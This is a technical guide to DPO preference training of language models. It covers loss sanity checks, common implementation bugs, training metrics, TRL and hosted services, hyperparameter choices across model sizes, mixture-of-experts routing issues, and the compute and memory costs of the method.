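To test the loss function by itself, use numbers with a known result. Thinking Machines publishes a small example with two pairs. The policy's log-probabilities are −2.0 and −1.5 for the chosen answers and −3.0 and −4.0 for the rejected ones. The reference's are −2.5 and −2.0 for the chosen answers and −2.5 and −3.0 for the rejected ones. A correct function gives these results:

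| β | Loss | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6624 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.6327 | 0.1250 |
| 0.5 | 0.4305 | 0.6250 |

The next test is to train repeatedly on a single batch of perhaps eight pairs. The loss should fall close to zero, and the accuracy should reach 100 percent. If it doesn't, the gradients may not be reaching the policy, the optimizer may hold the wrong weights, or the two answers in a pair may be identical after truncation. Learning-rate warm-up should be off for this test, because it makes the early updates too small to change the model much. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, raised the rate gradually from zero over the first 150 steps.

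During the same test, compute the reference log-probabilities of the batch at the beginning and again at the end. They should be identical.

A more demanding check is to reproduce a published model. Ai2 provides scripts for its Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 DPO models and a single-GPU debugging mode. When Ai2's developers reran the training, the new models performed about as well as the originals but differed slightly on individual benchmarks, so an exact match isn't a realistic goal.

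### Common bugs and their symptoms

| Bug | Symptom |
|---|---|
| The sum includes prompt tokens | Log-probabilities depend on prompt length, and chosen and rejected rewards drift together; the standard loss looks normal |
| The template differs from the one in SFT | The first loss is normal, but reference log-probabilities are unusually low; the trained model may print stray markers or fail to stop |
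| Dropout is on | The first loss isn't 0.693, and it changes when the same batch runs again |
| Truncation removes the answers | The affected pairs stay at exactly 0.693 |
| The reference and the policy are the same object | The loss stays at 0.693 on every batch while the model's answers change |
| The optimizer also updates a separate reference | The loss falls unusually fast, and the reference log-probabilities of a fixed batch change |
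| A restarted run copies the reference from the latest DPO checkpoint | The loss jumps back to 0.693 |
| The code averages over tokens instead of summing | Margins are far smaller than expected, and the loss falls slowly |
| Chosen and rejected are swapped | The metrics look healthy while the answers get worse |

Counting prompt tokens doesn't affect training with the standard DPO loss. Both sequences start with the same prompt, and a GPT-style model's predictions there depend only on the tokens so far, so the prompt adds the same amount to both log-probabilities. The margin is the difference between them, so the prompt cancels out of the loss and its gradient. Roitman warns that counting these tokens makes the model optimize the likelihood of the prompt and gives β the wrong effective value, but neither happens with this loss. It does distort the separate rewards in the log, and it harms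 training in versions of the loss that divide by length or use an answer's reward on its own, because the prompt terms no longer cancel. The mask is still necessary, but omitting it probably doesn't explain a failing run with the standard loss.

The same applies to any words the two answers share at the beginning. If both start with the same sentence, that sentence has no effect on the update, and training begins to distinguish the answers at the first token that differs.

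Truncation can make a preference pair useless for DPO. TRL's default limit is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and it cuts from the end. If the prompt alone fills the limit, both answers are removed and the model learns nothing from the pair. The same happens if the answers differ only after the cut. Even a mild cut removes the end marker, so the truncated answer doesn't train the model where to stop. The default would keep only about a tenth of an average answer from Olmo 3 Think. It helps to count the sequences over the limit before training, then raise the limit or drop the longest pairs. For models that take images, Hugging Face recommends turning the limit off, because truncation can remove image tokens and cause errors.

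Template errors are easiest to find by decoding one SFT example and one DPO example back into text, with the special tokens visible, and comparing them by eye. Common differences are a missing end marker, a second start-of-text token, or a system prompt present in only one stage. Some templates also insert text that isn't in the dataset. Thinking Machines' tutorial shows, for example, that the Qwen3.5 template places an empty reasoning block before each answer when reasoning mode is off. If the DPO code omits this block, it trains the model on a format that isn't used at inference.

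Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. In DPO, it makes the policy and the reference give different log-probabilities even when their weights are identical. The margins then start as random noise around zero, and because the loss function is convex, this noise raises the average loss slightly above 0.693, the loss at a margin of zero. TRL turns dropout off in both models by default.

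In Python, `ref = policy` makes the reference a second name for the policy, not a copy of it. Every log-ratio is then zero, and every pair keeps a weight of 0.5 throughout training. The policy still changes, because gradients flow through its own log-probabilities, but training loses the weighting that normally shrinks a pair's updates as the policy learns that preference. This is essentially the unlikelihood baseline that made a model repeat the word "when" in the 2023 DPO paper. If the no-gradient line is also missing, the gradients cancel and the model learns nothing.

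If the reference is a separate copy but the optimizer holds its weights and gradients reach them, training can lower the loss by making the chosen answer less probable under the reference and the rejected answer more probable. This widens the margin without improving the policy. Some methods update the reference on purpose. TRL's `sync_ref_model` option, which is off by default, replaces the reference every 512 steps with a mixture of 60 percent policy and 40 percent old reference, so the reference log-probabilities should change when it is on.

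### What the logs show

TRL and Ai2's script both log the following quantities, under nearly the same names:

| Metric | Meaning | Before the first update |
|---|---|---|
| `loss` | Average DPO loss | 0.693 |
| `rewards/chosen` | Average implicit reward of the chosen answers | 0 |
| `rewards/rejected` | Average implicit reward of the rejected answers | 0 |
| `rewards/margins` | Average difference between the two | 0 |
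| `rewards/accuracies` | Share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward | 0, or about 0.5 with rounding |
| `logps/chosen` | Average log-probability of the chosen answers under the policy | Same as the reference |
| `logps/rejected` | Average log-probability of the rejected answers under the policy | Same as the reference |

In a healthy run, the loss falls while the margin and accuracy rise. The chosen reward may rise or fall. A negative chosen reward means the chosen answers have become less probable than at the start. This is common in DPO and doesn't necessarily indicate a bug. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected answers less probable rather than making chosen answers more probable. If both rewards fall steeply, it's worth reading some of the model's answers before continuing.

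Minimizing the DPO loss directly increases the reward margin, so the margin on the training pairs will rise in almost any working run, including one that is overfitting or has its labels reversed. An earlier version of Hugging Face's documentation was therefore too optimistic in treating a rising margin as a sign that the model "is improving and generating better responses over time". Metrics on held-out pairs are more informative, because they show whether the preference carries over to new examples. TRL calculates them if the user supplies an evaluation dataset and turns on evaluation, which is off by default.

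Even held-out pairs only measure how the model scores answers that someone else wrote, but users care about what the model writes itself. So the loop should also save checkpoints during training, generate answers from each to a fixed set of prompts, and run the usual benchmarks. For example, Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* evaluates the trained model on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

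### The same job in TRL

TRL's `DPOTrainer` replaces most of the code above. As documented in August 2026, when 1.10.0 was the stable version, it needs only a model and a dataset. This script adds a few settings worth making explicit:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import DPOConfig, DPOTrainer

pairs = load_dataset("json", data_files="pairs.jsonl", split="train")

trainer = DPOTrainer(
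    model="path/to/sft-checkpoint",
    args=DPOConfig(
        output_dir="dpo-model",
        beta=0.1,            # the default
        max_length=4096,     # the default, 1024, may cut off answers
        logging_steps=1,
    ),
    train_dataset=pairs,
)
trainer.train()
```

The script doesn't set `ref_model`, so the trainer defaults to using the policy's initial state, here the SFT checkpoint, as the reference model. The trainer also tokenizes the data and builds the masks. It applies the model's chat template to records that contain chat messages, but the user has to format plain strings beforehand.

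The trainer loads the tokenizer and its template from the model's folder. If the SFT program used a custom template and didn't save it with the tokenizer, DPO may run with a different one and give no warning.

Setting `peft_config` trains small LoRA matrices instead of the full model, and `precompute_ref_log_probs` computes and stores the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. `loss_type` selects either standard DPO (`"sigmoid"`) or one of more than a dozen alternative losses. Ai2's script defaults to a length-normalized loss, so the same β and data can give quite different results in the two programs.

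Many tutorials use older versions of TRL. In earlier Hugging Face documentation, users create a reference model themselves and pass β to the trainer, whereas β now belongs in `DPOConfig`. Even Roitman's 2026 example uses `tokenizer` and `max_prompt_length`, which are not in the current documentation. The trainer now takes the tokenizer as `processing_class`, and `max_length` covers the prompt and answer together. If a tutorial script fails with an unexpected-argument error, an outdated argument is the likely reason.

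### Hosted services

Some companies run DPO on their own servers, so the user only uploads preference pairs and chooses a few settings. OpenAI still offers this to some existing customers, but it is a poor choice for a new project because OpenAI is phasing it out. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs on May 7, 2026 from organizations that had never run one, and on July 2 from those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start jobs until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, along with their fine-tuned versions, so a model trained in early December would normally be available for less than six weeks.

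OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists four DPO settings for those who can use the service: batch size, β, a learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Users can set β from 0 to 2 or let the platform choose it. The service accepts only text, and each of the two answers must be a version of the conversation's last message. OpenAI's guide to DPO recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers first and starting DPO from the resulting model. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 safety categories and blocks its deployment if it fails too many examples in any category.

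Hosted fine-tuning services let outsiders train a closed model, but users can't inspect the loss mask, replace the reference model or download the weights. For instance, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran DPO on GPT-4.1 mini in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* to study how training towards one side of a value disagreement affects a model's ability to represent the other. They define β the other way round from the usual convention, so a larger value holds the model less tightly to the reference. Microsoft's Azure documentation from July 2025 also listed DPO as available for GPT-4o and two GPT-4.1 models, including versions that users had already fine-tuned with SFT.

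Hosted training is easier to find for open models. Together AI starts a DPO job on a Llama model with one command, which specifies the data file, the method and β. The service calculates the loss only on the answers, so it ignores the SFT option to train on inputs as well. In its long-context LoRA training, the two answers share the context window, which cuts a 32,000-token limit to 16,000 for each. AWS's *DPO* page describes a similar service.

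Tinker gives users more control because they write or adapt the training script, while Thinking Machines runs the model on its own hardware. Tinker's DPO code computes the reference log-probabilities and the loss, and saves checkpoints. It uses the initial weights as the reference model unless the user names another.

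## Which training settings must change after supervised fine-tuning?

The learning rate has to be lower for DPO than for SFT, usually by a factor of ten or more. DPO also adds a hyperparameter, β, and needs far fewer updates. Developers generally make at most one pass through the preference pairs, compared with about two passes through the SFT data.

The table shows settings from five published models. The first four are from Ai2. The last is an open model from AMD, with settings from *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026). In the learning rates, 5e-5 means 0.00005.

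| Model | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate | SFT rate ÷ DPO rate | β | Pairs per update | Passes through the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 5e-5 | 8e-8 | 625 | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 8e-5 | 1e-6 | 80 | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5e-6 | 5e-7 | 10 | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 2e-6 | 2e-7 | 10 | 5 | 128 | 1 |
| Instella-MoE 16B | 1e-4 | 8e-8 | 1,250 | 5 | 256 | 0.75 |

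Olmo 3 Think 7B used 150,000 pairs at 128 pairs per update, which gives about 1,170 updates. Instella-MoE had only about 440 because it used larger batches and stopped after three quarters as many pairs.

Other settings change less. Tulu 3 used a linearly decaying learning rate in both stages but lengthened the warm-up from 3 to 10 percent of the run. It also halved the maximum sequence length, from 4,096 tokens to 2,048, and Olmo 3 Think 7B cut it from about 32,000 tokens to 16,000.

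### Why DPO needs smaller steps and an early stop

Most developers use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the scale of the loss. If the Olmo developers had kept the SFT learning rate for their Think model, each DPO update would have moved the weights about 625 times as far as it did.

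The learning rate and the number of updates must be low enough to limit how much DPO changes the model. SFT can use large steps because it has to teach a base model a new format, and its loss compares every token with a written example. DPO starts from a model that already answers well. Its loss measures only how much the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one, so it doesn't directly measure whether the model's other answers are getting worse. The loss also keeps falling as the margin widens, even after the model has learned the useful part of the preference.

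Olmo's developers found that scores rose with more preference training up to a point, which depended on the task, and then fell. They therefore tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate. Training on fewer pairs differs slightly from stopping a longer run early, because the shorter run still completes its learning-rate decay.

Some tasks are less sensitive to these settings. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) tuned DPO on GPT-2 for paraphrase detection, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect one as the rejected answer. The lowest learning rate tested, 5e-6, and a β of 0.2 each did only slightly better than the alternatives. Poor settings can do much less damage when the model chooses between two short labels than when it writes open-ended text.

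Very low learning rates also make numerical precision more important. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00000008 would leave a weight of that size unchanged after rounding. The optimizer needs a 32-bit copy of the weights to accumulate such small updates. Standard mixed-precision training keeps one, but a program that stores and updates the weights only in bfloat16 may barely train the model.

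### Length-normalized DPO and its β

The β of 5 in Ai2's models is not fifty times stronger than the usual 0.1, because these models use a different loss. Length-normalized DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, written |y|:

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − (β/|y_l|) · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The length-normalized DPO loss uses the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum, which is meant to reduce preference training's tendency to favour long answers.

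For an answer of a given length, β/|y| plays the part of the standard β:

| Answer length | Standard β equivalent to a normalized β of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.1 |
| 500 tokens | 0.01 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0005 |

In the earlier worked example, the chosen answer had a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3. If the answers have 40 and 60 tokens, the normalized margin with β = 5 is 5 × 2/40 + 5 × 3/60 = 0.5, the same as the standard margin with β = 0.1. If both answers are ten times as long but have the same total log-ratios, the standard margin is still 0.5, but the normalized one is only 0.05.

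No single conversion of β works for a whole dataset, because answers differ in length. The two answers in a pair can also differ in length, which gives them different effective values of β. The partition function then no longer cancels as it did in the original derivation, so length normalization is a practical adjustment that doesn't follow exactly from the RLHF objective. A developer who switches between the two losses has to tune β again.

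### What Ai2's comparison showed

Ai2 compared several methods before choosing the normalized loss for Tulu 3. All runs started from the same early SFT checkpoint and used UltraFeedback. The scores are averages over Ai2's benchmarks.

| Method | Learning rate | β | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no further training | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 5e-7 | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
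| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 1e-7 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5e-7 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

PPO reached 55.5 at best, and SimPO, a reference-free method, reached 52.9. Only length-normalized DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint, and Ai2 chose it for the final models.

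The results are weaker evidence for length normalization than they first appear, because Ai2 tried six settings of the normalized loss and only one of the standard loss, which used three passes. At the same learning rate and number of passes, the normalized loss scored between 46.8 and 55.7, so standard DPO's 55.2 was near the top of that range. The largest improvement came from cutting training from three passes to one, which raised the normalized loss's score from 53.4 to 57.3 with the learning rate and β unchanged. Standard DPO might have gained from the same change, but Ai2 didn't test it.

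The other runs fit the same explanation. With three passes over the data, each increase in β from 2 to 15 helped, and so did a lower learning rate at β = 5. Both changes limit how far the model moves from its starting point. The worst run scored almost nine points lower than the model without preference training.

### How β and the learning rate interact

Raising β holds the policy closer to the reference, but β also multiplies the gradient, so it can change the size of each update. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separated these effects by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't rescale gradients as AdamW does. At a fixed learning rate, the model moved furthest from the reference at an intermediate β, even though lower values should hold it less closely. The KL divergence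 was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but the model hardly moved at the lowest value, 0.0005.

Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model. Let Δ be the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss pushes on this gap with strength β · σ(−βΔ). Suppose training on a pair effectively stops when the strength falls below some small tolerance τ. The gap then ends at

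Δ = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

At the start of training, Δ is zero and the strength is β/2. If β is below 2τ, this strength is already too low and the pair has almost no effect. The final gap is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks as β increases further. In this experiment τ was about 0.0006, so pairs had almost no effect when β was below about 0.0012.

These thresholds don't apply directly to ordinary DPO runs. AdamW's rescaling partly hides the effect, although Kruzhilov still found it with AdamW at very small β. The learning rate and β are best chosen together, since a poor result at a low β may come from updates that were too weak.

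Comparing losses between runs with different values of β is also misleading, because the loss depends on β times the log-ratio gap. A gap of 5 with β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. A gap of 50 with β = 0.01 gives the same loss, although the second model has moved ten times as far from the reference model on that pair. Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss with the same optimum, in which β no longer directly sets the size of the update.

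### The best settings across model sizes

*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) calls β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6 standard choices for DPO. These values are a reasonable starting point, but a much larger experiment suggests they won't suit every model.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They ran SFT on each model at a learning rate of 3e-5, then one pass of standard DPO on about 259,000 pairs from the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data, with 128 pairs per update. They tried the same nine combinations of DPO learning rate (1e-6, 2e-6 and 4e-6) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) at every model size, and added more where results looked promising, for a total of up to 18 at one size. They evaluated the models on four chat benchmarks, scored by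 another language model, and seven tests with fixed answers, in areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions.

Poor settings could cancel the benefit of DPO. For the 4B model, the best combination of settings scored 176 points above the SFT checkpoint on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and the worst combinations scored below the checkpoint. The best and worst were about 295 points apart, which means the best model would win about 84 percent of direct comparisons with the worst.

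The best combinations, with the learning rate first and β second, were:

| Qwen3 size | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 |

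The best learning rate generally fell as model size increased, although it rose between 0.6B and 1.7B. At 8B, the best rate for the fixed-answer tests was ten times the best rate for chat. A β of 0.01 gave the best overall results at every size, but it was the lowest value tested, so the optimum may be lower. Each combination had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the close results.

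### When settings fail to transfer

A common way to save money is to tune settings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one. In these experiments, that worked only between some sizes. On the chat benchmarks, the nine shared combinations of settings ranked similarly at 0.6B and 1.7B, and fairly similarly at 4B, 8B and 14B. But every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that did well on the small models tended to do badly on the larger ones. Across all benchmarks, the best shared combination for the 1.7B model was the worst of the nine for the 4B model.

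Changing the preference data also changed the best settings for the larger models. Mahadik and colleagues kept the same SFT checkpoints and repeated the nine combinations with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. At 0.6B, the same settings worked best on both datasets. At 8B and 14B, the best settings on each dataset were the worst on the other. On UltraFeedback, these larger models did best with a learning rate of 4e-6 and a β of 0.04, the highest values in the grid. The higher learning rate may have partly made up for a shorter run, with about 470 updates compared with about 2,030 in the main experiment, but the study didn't test this.

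Ai2 saw the same sensitivity on a smaller scale with Tulu 3 70B. On one mixture of pairs, a learning rate of 5e-7 gave a score of 72.7 and 2e-7 gave 71.2. On the mixture Ai2 finally chose, 2e-7 did better, with 74.4 against 71.1 for 5e-7.

The best values for the extra coefficients in DPO variants also depend on the model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* tuned two variants that also use numerical ratings of the answers. The best coefficients for Zephyr-7B were not the best for the SmolLM2 family, a difference that the paper's theory didn't predict.

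### How to choose without running everything

The loss on held-out pairs was a poor guide to choosing settings, though it takes the least compute to measure. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the combination with the lowest validation loss, its benchmark result was on average about halfway between the best and the worst. At 0.6B, this combination was the worst for chat. Part of the problem is that the loss depends on β, but comparing only runs with the same β didn't fix it. Reward accuracy on the training pairs ranked learning rates well for the two smallest models but not for the larger ones. Settings should therefore be chosen by evaluating answers the model generates.

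Partial runs were more useful. After 600 updates, about 30 percent of the run, the ranking of the combinations already resembled the final one, with a correlation of 0.85 for the 0.6B model and 0.63 for the 14B model, where 1 would mean an identical order. For the 4B model, the combination leading at that point also finished first. Checking much earlier is risky, because after 200 updates the chat rankings for the 8B and 14B models still matched the final ones poorly.

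A developer could therefore start with a small grid of learning rates and β values on the actual model and dataset, stop every run at about 30 percent, and finish only the best few. The learning-rate schedule should still be set for the full length, as it was in the study, so that the best runs can continue from where they stopped. If the best settings are at the edge of the grid, the developer should extend it. More elaborate search methods beat random search in the study's simulations, but only with a time budget equal to eight full runs, with two running in parallel.

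The evaluation should include several benchmarks, because the best settings often differed from one fixed-answer test to another. Chat benchmarks gave more consistent rankings. Two judge models ranked the settings almost identically at 1.7B parameters and above but differently at 0.6B, so very small models are poor stand-ins for larger ones in this kind of tuning.

### Mixture-of-experts models need another change

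In some models, settings kept from pretraining can spoil DPO even with a suitable learning rate. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many sub-networks called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Instella-MoE has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and uses six per token, plus two that process every token, so only 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters are active at a time.

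Developers have to stop the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. Instella-MoE's training used two mechanisms for this. One adds a bias to each expert's selection score and adjusts it after every update, so that underused experts become more likely to be chosen. The other adds a small penalty to the loss when experts are used unevenly.

When Liu and colleagues first ran DPO with both mechanisms on, training converged normally, but the model scored below its SFT checkpoint on benchmarks. The same recipe didn't cause this problem in a dense model, which has no router. They suspected that the load balancing was adjusting too fast relative to the rest of the network, since they had configured it for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. The biases change by 0.001 per update regardless of the learning rate, so at the DPO learning rate of 0.00000008, they could change substantially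 while the rest of the network barely changed.

The researchers then compared two otherwise identical DPO runs with the SFT model:

| | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose top expert differed from the SFT model's | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap between the sets of six experts (1 = identical) | 0.42 | 0.94 |

With load balancing on, more than half of the tokens had a new top expert, although nothing in the preference pairs required this. Liu and colleagues report that with the bias updates and the penalty both off, DPO improved answer quality and preserved the model's reasoning. They switched both off together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused more of the damage. For a DPO run on a similar model, the safest starting point is to freeze the biases and set the penalty's coefficient to zero, then check on a fixed set of prompts that the routing still matches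 the SFT checkpoint's.

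## How much compute and memory does DPO add?

Training on one preference pair takes about 2.7 times as many operations as SFT on one answer of the same length. DPO also needs memory for a frozen reference model and for two answers at a time. Standard techniques remove most of the extra memory. Even without them, DPO uses much less compute than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't generate any answers during training.

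### Operations per pair

Let N be the number of parameters and L the number of tokens in a sequence (the prompt plus one answer). A forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two-to-one ratio to compare post-training methods. Together the two passes take about 6N operations per token, so SFT on one sequence takes about 6NL.

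DPO runs two sequences through two models:

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Policy, forward and backward, chosen answer | 6NL |
| Policy, forward and backward, rejected answer | 6NL |
| Reference, forward only, both answers | 4NL |
| Total for one pair | 16NL |

Most of the increase in compute over SFT comes from processing two answers per prompt. For a model with N parameters, DPO takes 8N operations per token and SFT takes 6N, so training on a DPO dataset takes only a third more compute than training on an SFT dataset with the same number of tokens.

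Training a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on 100,000 pairs, with 1,000 tokens in each sequence, takes about 1.1 × 10^19 operations. An Nvidia H100 GPU can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-tuned training program reaches around 40 percent of that, the share that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes in its cost estimates. At this rate, the DPO run takes 7.9 GPU-hours, or about an hour on eight GPUs. SFT on 100,000 answers of the same length takes 2.9 GPU-hours.

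Both are tiny compared with pretraining. By the same formula, training the base model for Olmo 3 Think 7B took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. Its DPO stage, with 150,000 pairs, would take about 2.7 × 10^20, or about 0.1 percent as many, even if every sequence reached the limit of 16,000 tokens.

Gradient checkpointing, which TRL turns on by default, lowers the ratio from 2.7 to 2.5. It saves memory by discarding most intermediate results and computing them again during the backward pass, which adds an extra forward pass through the policy. SFT then takes 8NL and DPO 20NL.

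The formula also leaves out the part of attention compute that grows with sequence length. In a typical 7B model with 32 layers of width 4,096, this part adds about 4 percent to the formula's estimate at 2,000 tokens and 30 percent at 16,000. At the same length, it raises the compute for SFT and DPO by the same percentage, but preference data may have longer answers than the SFT data.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out that DPO also normally repeats work by processing the shared prompt twice, once with each answer. With a prompt of 1,500 tokens and two answers of 500 each, this means processing 4,000 tokens. Processing the prompt only once would reduce the total to 2,500. Standard loops don't do this because the code would have to let each answer attend to the prompt but not to the other answer.

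### Where the memory goes

Mixed-precision training with Adam usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The 16-bit weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a 32-bit copy of the weight takes 4, and the two running averages that Adam keeps take 8 in total. A 7B model therefore needs 112 GB before it processes any text. An H100 has 80 GB, so full fine-tuning of a 7B model needs more than one GPU even for SFT.

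The DPO reference model has no gradients or optimizer state, so a 16-bit copy takes only 2 bytes per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that adds 14 GB, an eighth of the 112 GB taken by the weights, gradients and optimizer state of the model being trained.

The rest of the memory use depends on the batch. The GPU has to keep activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. With gradient checkpointing, the GPU keeps mainly the inputs to each layer. It also has to hold the logits for the whole vocabulary at every position. The table compares a 7B model with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

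| Memory | 7B model, 2,048 tokens per sequence | GPT-2, 1,024 tokens per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and Adam state | 112 GB | 2.0 GB |
| 16-bit reference model | 14 GB | 0.25 GB |
| Layer inputs for one pair | 1.1 GB | 0.04 GB |
| One 32-bit copy of the logits for one pair | 2.1 GB | 0.4 GB |

The 7B figures are for a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000. GPT-2 has 12 layers of width 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

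The logits also take up memory, which is easy to overlook. TRL's default batch is eight pairs per GPU, with up to 1,024 tokens in each sequence. For the 7B model, one 32-bit copy of the logits for that batch takes up to 8.4 GB, and computing the log-probabilities can require more than one copy at a time. For GPT-2, the same batch produces 3.3 GB of logits, more than the model's weights, gradients and Adam state together. Training GPT-2 on one pair at a time should fit in about 4 GB.

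Gradient accumulation is therefore the first thing to try when a run exceeds the available memory. The program processes fewer pairs at once and adds up their gradients over several rounds before it updates the weights. This reduces the memory used by activations and logits without changing the number of operations, but it doesn't reduce the 126 GB for the two models.

The reference model's numerical format also affects memory use. According to Hugging Face, TRL loads a model in 32-bit precision if the user gives its name without choosing a format. The policy still needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because weights already in 32-bit don't need a separate 32-bit copy. But the reference for a 7B model takes 28 GB in 32-bit, compared with 14 GB in 16-bit.

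### Storing the reference log-probabilities

Storing the reference log-probabilities in advance removes the need to keep the reference model in memory. They take almost no space. Each pair needs only two numbers, so 260,000 pairs take about 2 MB.

The training loop then takes 12NL operations per pair, twice as many as SFT. The total falls only if the program uses the stored values more than once. In a single pass through the data, the 4NL of reference work moves from the loop to the preparation. With three passes, the total is 40NL per pair instead of 48NL.

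A hyperparameter search can save more, because the stored values don't depend on β or the learning rate. Nine runs on the same pairs would take 112NL per pair instead of 144NL if the program saves the values to disk and reuses them. Computing them can also use larger batches than training, since it keeps no activations for a backward pass. In TRL, `precompute_ref_batch_size` sets this batch size separately.

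Precomputed reference log-probabilities are valid only for the checkpoint, chat template and truncation length that produced them, so the developer has to recompute them if any of these changes. Precomputing also rules out methods that update the reference model during training, and it requires the developer to have all the preference pairs beforehand.

### Using LoRA to recover the reference

LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the policy and the reference can share one copy of the original weights. The program uses the added matrices in the policy's forward pass and switches them off in the reference's, which leaves the model as it was before LoRA training.

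For a 7B model, the frozen 16-bit weights take 14 GB. LoRA with rank 64 on all the main weight matrices adds about 160 million trainable parameters, which take 2.6 GB at 16 bytes each. The total is about 17 GB, compared with 126 GB for full DPO. If LoRA's quality is good enough for the task, no other single technique saves as much memory. Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits reduces their 14 GB to about 3.5 GB.

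The saving in operations is smaller. The backward pass skips the gradients for the frozen weights, about half its work, but it still carries gradients back through every layer. With LoRA, SFT takes about 4NL operations and DPO about 12NL, so DPO takes three times as many operations as SFT, compared with 2.7 times without LoRA.

This method gives the right reference only if the frozen weights are the SFT checkpoint. If a developer used LoRA for SFT and continues to train the same matrices in DPO, switching them off gives the base model instead of the SFT checkpoint. To avoid this, the developer can merge the SFT matrices into the main weights before DPO, or keep a frozen copy of them for the reference's forward pass. LoRA also needs a higher learning rate. Hugging Face suggests about 1e-5 for DPO with LoRA, ten times TRL's default.

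### Processing the two answers separately

The usual DPO loop runs the chosen and rejected sequences in one batch. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) ran them separately when training Tulu 3 70B and also stored the reference log-probabilities. In tests on a Llama 3.1 model, the two changes reduced peak memory and left the training loss almost the same.

In *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how a joint batch affects speed and memory when training Qwen3-4B with LoRA on eight accelerators with 32 GB each. Combining the answers in one batch shortened a training step by 5 percent, from 18.2 to 17.3 seconds, but raised peak memory from 18.6 to 23.6 GB.

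Even with separate forward passes, the program has to keep the activations of both answers in memory, because the loss depends on both and an ordinary backward pass can't start until both have been run. *TeleBoost* (2026), which covers training for video-generation models, identifies this as the cause of DPO's high peak memory and proposes decoupling the two backward passes.

A program can do this because both halves of the gradient have the same weight, β · σ(−margin), which is a single number. The program runs the rejected answer forward without keeping its activations, then runs the chosen answer forward, calculates the weight and completes the chosen answer's backward pass. It then frees the chosen answer's activations and runs the rejected answer again, this time with gradients. The update is the same, and the only extra compute is one forward pass, 2NL.

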